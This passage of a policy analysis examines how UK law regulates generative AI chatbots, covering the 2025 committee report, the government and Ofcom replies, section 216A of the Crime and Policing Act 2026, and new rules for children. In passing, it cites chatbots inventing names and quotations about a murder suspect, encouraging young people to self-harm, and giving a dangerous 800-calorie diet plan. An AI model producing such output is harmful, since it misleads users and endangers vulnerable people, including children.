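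The Act therefore had two gaps. It did not regulate private chatbots, whatever they produced, and its duties did not cover lawful falsehoods shown to adults, whether a person or a machine had written them. The committee identified both gaps but did not separate them clearly. Much of its evidence of AI misinformation concerns services the Act already regulated, such as Google's search engine and the social networks where propagandists would post their messages, so regulating private chatbots would do little about these cases.

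5Rights, a children's rights charity that welcomed the report, argues in *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes* that AI tools should be regulated because they are widely available and people need little money or effort to make harmful material with them. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of an earlier year. These videos are already illegal, but people can make them with a tool that has no sharing or search function, which is a strong argument for closing the gap in which services are regulated.

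Full Fact was more concerned with the gap in content. It wanted clear rules for AI before harm occurred, and an amendment to the Act to address misinformation's harm to society and democracy. Its model was the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public security. That duty to mitigate goes further than the assessment in paragraph 76.

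The Free Speech Union opposed further regulation. It called rules on generative AI premature because the technology was new and had many legitimate uses. It also warned that companies facing fines would remove lawful posts to be safe. Its main example was the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Social media companies suppressed discussion of the theory during the pandemic, and the head of the World Health Organization later wrote that scientists could not rule it out. The committee's own principle that nobody should be an arbiter of truth supports part of this argument.

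This is a strong objection to making platforms remove people's posts, but a weaker one to regulating a chatbot's own answers. The provider's training already influences how the model responds to a question about a suspect. If the model answers "I don't know", nobody's post is removed. A provider could also reduce invented names and quotations without taking sides in a public dispute.

Misleading answers are harder to regulate on disputed subjects. If Ofcom could penalise misleading answers about the origin of a virus, providers would have a reason to make their models repeat the official view or refuse to answer. This would also limit users' freedom of expression, which includes the right to receive information. A duty limited to fabricated facts would fit the committee's principles better than one covering everything "misleading", but the committee did not draw that distinction.

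## The government's and Ofcom's responses, and later moves to legislate

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published separate replies from the government and Ofcom on 17 October 2025 as HC 1397. The government rejected new legislation on generative AI, saying that the Online Safety Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. Less than five months later, ministers told a member of the House of Lords that some of these services "remain unregulated". Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act to such services, but in mid-November 2026 the Act still imposed no duties on private chatbots with no search function.

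### The replies of October 2025

The government agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but rejected several of its recommendations. It also declined to change the rules on digital advertising but said it would keep them "under review", according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). Another law firm, Wiggin, says the reply contains a lot of discussion but few commitments to act. On generative AI, the government pointed to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. The Institute can't impose duties on chatbot companies, so its work does not fill a gap in regulation.

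Ofcom cannot change the Act, but it could have supported the committee's request. MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) reports that Ofcom also resisted new obligations for generative AI and for small but risky platforms. That position is hard to reconcile with the evidence Ofcom's Mark Bunting gave in April, when he agreed with Onwurah that there seemed to be a large gap.

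The government had a reasonable case for waiting. The Act already applied to the committee's best examples from the 2024 unrest and to many chatbots with search or sharing functions. The duties on illegal content were only seven months old, so it was too early to judge how well they worked. A law against misleading AI output would also have reopened the argument over legal but harmful content. The minister Kanishka Narayan later said in evidence for the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026) that Parliament had decided, after a very long debate, not to treat such content in the same way as illegal content.

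But none of this shows that the Act covered private chatbots. Ofcom could enforce the Act only against companies that had duties under it.

Onwurah said the committee was "not convinced" that the Act already covered generative AI. In PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*, she asked why the government and Ofcom had accepted most of the conclusions but stopped short of the recommendations. Her remark that the government "seems complacent" was about the viral spread of legal but harmful misinformation, not chatbots. On AI, she argued that more would need to be done because the technology was developing so fast. This was a weak reply because the speed of development does not show which services the Act leaves out, and Bunting's evidence would have supported her case better.

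Full Fact's policy lead, Azzurra Moores, called the government's decision a "missed opportunity" and criticised its "business-as-usual" tone.

### How the government changed its position

On 12 November 2025, less than four weeks after the replies, an MP asked Narayan what he could do about chatbots that encouraged young people to harm themselves. He answered that the Act covered some chatbots and that the Secretary of State had commissioned work on any gaps. Onwurah then asked when the Act covered a chatbot's advice. According to Westminster Brief, he replied that chatbots involving "live search and user-to-user engagement" were in scope. Either feature is enough, although his wording could suggest that both are needed. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson objected that this left out one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms occurred. Narayan promised to work with Ofcom on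 the question and report back.

The next push to legislate followed a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people used to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the scandal because of limits in how the Act applied to chatbots. X already had duties over illegal images in its users' posts, so Ofcom presumably lacked power over Grok as a tool. The government promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the duties on illegal content.

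Two ministers gave a fuller explanation on 2 March 2026, when they proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application" to generative AI. It did not cover services that drew answers only from their underlying model and had no function for sharing content.

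The committee had already identified this gap in services, but ministers now described it more precisely. They said they had identified it "following work with Ofcom". But Talitha Rowland, the official who gave evidence alongside Baroness Jones, had told MPs in April 2025 that the Act's coverage was not comprehensive. The department therefore knew about the limits nearly six months before the government told the committee that the Act regulated AI services.

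### The power to regulate AI services

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to go further than the government and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and Parliament gave it the power to do so in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April.

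Section 248 of the new Act inserts a section 216A into the Online Safety Act. It has been in force since Royal Assent, but it places no duties on providers by itself. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. This includes private chatbots with no search function.

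The regulations could require a chatbot's provider to assess the risk of illegal output, take steps to reduce that risk, and give users a way to report such output and complain. They could also allow Ofcom to demand information from the provider and fine it. Ministers may exempt some kinds of AI service or set thresholds for extra duties, as the Act does for categorised services.

Extending the Act to chatbots takes more than adding them to a list, because the Act does not settle whose intention counts when a chatbot composes an illegal answer. Ministers could decide this under section 216A, which allows them to amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool. The power covers almost all of the Act, but not its definition of "harm". Hanson and Levitt argued that leaving the details to regulations would allow the government to consult on new risks and then act quickly. The disadvantage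 is that Parliament approved the power without seeing the duties that regulations might impose.

The power is also limited to illegal content and crime. It might cover a chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves, because ministers have made encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence. It probably would not cover the 800-calorie diet plan in Imran Ahmed's evidence, which was dangerous but not obviously illegal. It also would not cover giving a false name for a murder suspect if doing so broke no law.

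The Secretary of State must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless ministers lay draft regulations before Parliament first. The Commons Library's briefing, as updated by Woodhouse in October, still described the services in scope as user-to-user and search services. The online safety minister, Ian Murray, described the Act's duties in the same way on 16 November.

The Crime and Policing Act deals with some AI tools more directly. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that the Act creates offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material, which apply to individuals and companies. The offences apply whether or not a tool lets users share what they make, so they address one of the best arguments for regulating private tools, the rise in AI-generated videos of child abuse.

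On the day the Act received Royal Assent, Onwurah asked for further action in a letter to the Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, and to Narayan, which the committee published on 15 May. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State* (2026), she wrote that the government had accepted almost all of the 2025 report's conclusions but almost none of its recommendations. She also named AI chatbots using "closed databases" as a gap in the Online Safety Act. This seems to mean chatbots that do not search the live web, which are the services that section 216A allows ministers to regulate. The gap did remain, because ministers had only just gained the power to close it.

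### New rules for children

A second law allows ministers to protect children from content that is harmful but legal. Section 70 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers require internet services to prevent or restrict access by children below a chosen age. They can apply this to a whole service or to particular features, and can limit how long or at what times of day children use them. The section does not name chatbots, but ministers can specify any internet service, so they could, for example, limit the time a 14-year-old spends with an AI companion.

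In June 2026 the government announced how it planned to use this power. The main measure is a ban on social media for under-16s. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, reported that the planned restrictions were expected to extend to chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that ministers will put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and the changes should take effect in spring 2027.

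Many children will use chatbots in the meantime. Ofcom research from November 2026, reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, found that 81 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of adults. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so every day. About 9 per cent of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to, the kind of use that worried the MPs who questioned Narayan.

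On 8 September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced a law to make large technology companies build protections against nude images into children's phones and tablets. The government would also require apps with child users to stop those children seeing or sharing nudity. She made no proposals on chatbots or misinformation in the statement. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records her saying that Apple and Google had made significant commitments, but that these still did not meet the scale of the problem.

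Ofcom's new codes are further along, but they were not in force in November either. Murray put one new code and amendments to four existing ones before Parliament on 16 November (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue them, and they take effect 21 days later. They recommend technology that detects child sexual abuse images and terrorist material, and measures to keep illegal content out of children's feeds. They would help with AI-generated abuse images on a social network, but not with private chatbots.

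### Whether the Act needs replacing

The committee had argued that the Act was weak on AI partly because it regulated technology and content instead of following principles. Some of the people who shaped the Act disagree. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government drew up its first detailed plans, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that he had deliberately avoided a list of dos and don'ts. He said he chose a general duty of care because a list would go out of date almost as soon as it was written, though he admitted that he was not the most impartial judge.

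Wright put much of the blame on Ofcom, saying that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, gave the example of Ofcom telling the peers that platforms had no obligation to look proactively for illegal content. He thought the duty to prevent access to such content required them to do so. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work influenced the Act, also wanted to keep its approach. She warned that introducing something entirely new would give companies less reason to comply with the current rules.

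These are good reasons to keep the Act's duties on social networks and to enforce them more strictly. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help with private chatbots, because the Act places no duties on them for Ofcom to enforce. Woods herself said the Act covered only "a particular segment of the market". Extending it under section 216A would close much of that gap for illegal content without making social networks start again under a new law.

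### What became of the recommendations

The table compares the committee's main recommendations on generative AI with the measures that followed.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers assess the risks of their AI platforms | Ministers can require this for illegal content, but not for lawful misleading content | Not yet; partly if ministers use the power |
| Providers explain their models and guardrails to Ofcom | Ministers can let Ofcom demand information about illegal content and crime | Not yet; partly if ministers use the power |
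| Users can give feedback, complain and flag outputs | Ministers can require reporting and complaints systems for illegal content | Not yet; partly if ministers use the power |
| Providers protect children from harmful outputs | Ministers can restrict children's access, and plan rules for 2027 | Not yet; partly once rules cover chatbots |
| Researchers get information about AI systems | None of the new measures requires this of private chatbots | No |
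| Platforms label AI-generated media | None of the new measures requires this | No |
| A crisis protocol covers AI platforms | Murray did not list one among Ofcom's code changes | No |

If ministers used section 216A to make AI services regulated services, researchers could still benefit indirectly, because the existing provisions on researchers' access could then apply to those services. Section 216A is less likely to lead to labelling of all AI-generated pictures, because a power to reduce the risks of illegal content is a poor basis for such a broad requirement.

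The committee deserves only limited credit for the new power. It publicly identified the gap before ministers acknowledged it, and Onwurah pressed Narayan about it in the Commons. But Hanson and Levitt credited the work with Ofcom and did not mention the committee, while Tech Policy Press points to the Grok scandal. The scandal probably mattered more than the committee, since the government had rejected the committee's recommendation before the scandal and promised a new law afterwards.

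The committee had also asked ministers and Ofcom to agree on what the Act did about misinformation. They were still giving different accounts in April 2026, when the Foreign Affairs Committee asked Narayan about 1,300 automated accounts, created in Iran, that had posed as Scottish nationalists. Foreign interference is one of the few kinds of misinformation that platforms must act against. Emily Thornberry, who chairs that committee, read out a letter in which Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, called the conditions for the foreign interference offence "a high bar". Narayan called the bar low, because a platform needs only reasonable grounds to infer interference. Both can be right about part of the test, since a platform does not need conclusive proof but must have grounds to infer every element of the offence. The disagreement matters because Ofcom will demand less of platforms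 if it thinks the threshold is high.

None of the new measures covers lawful misinformation seen by adults, and more people are turning to AI for news. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that a fifth of UK adults now use tools such as ChatGPT for this purpose.
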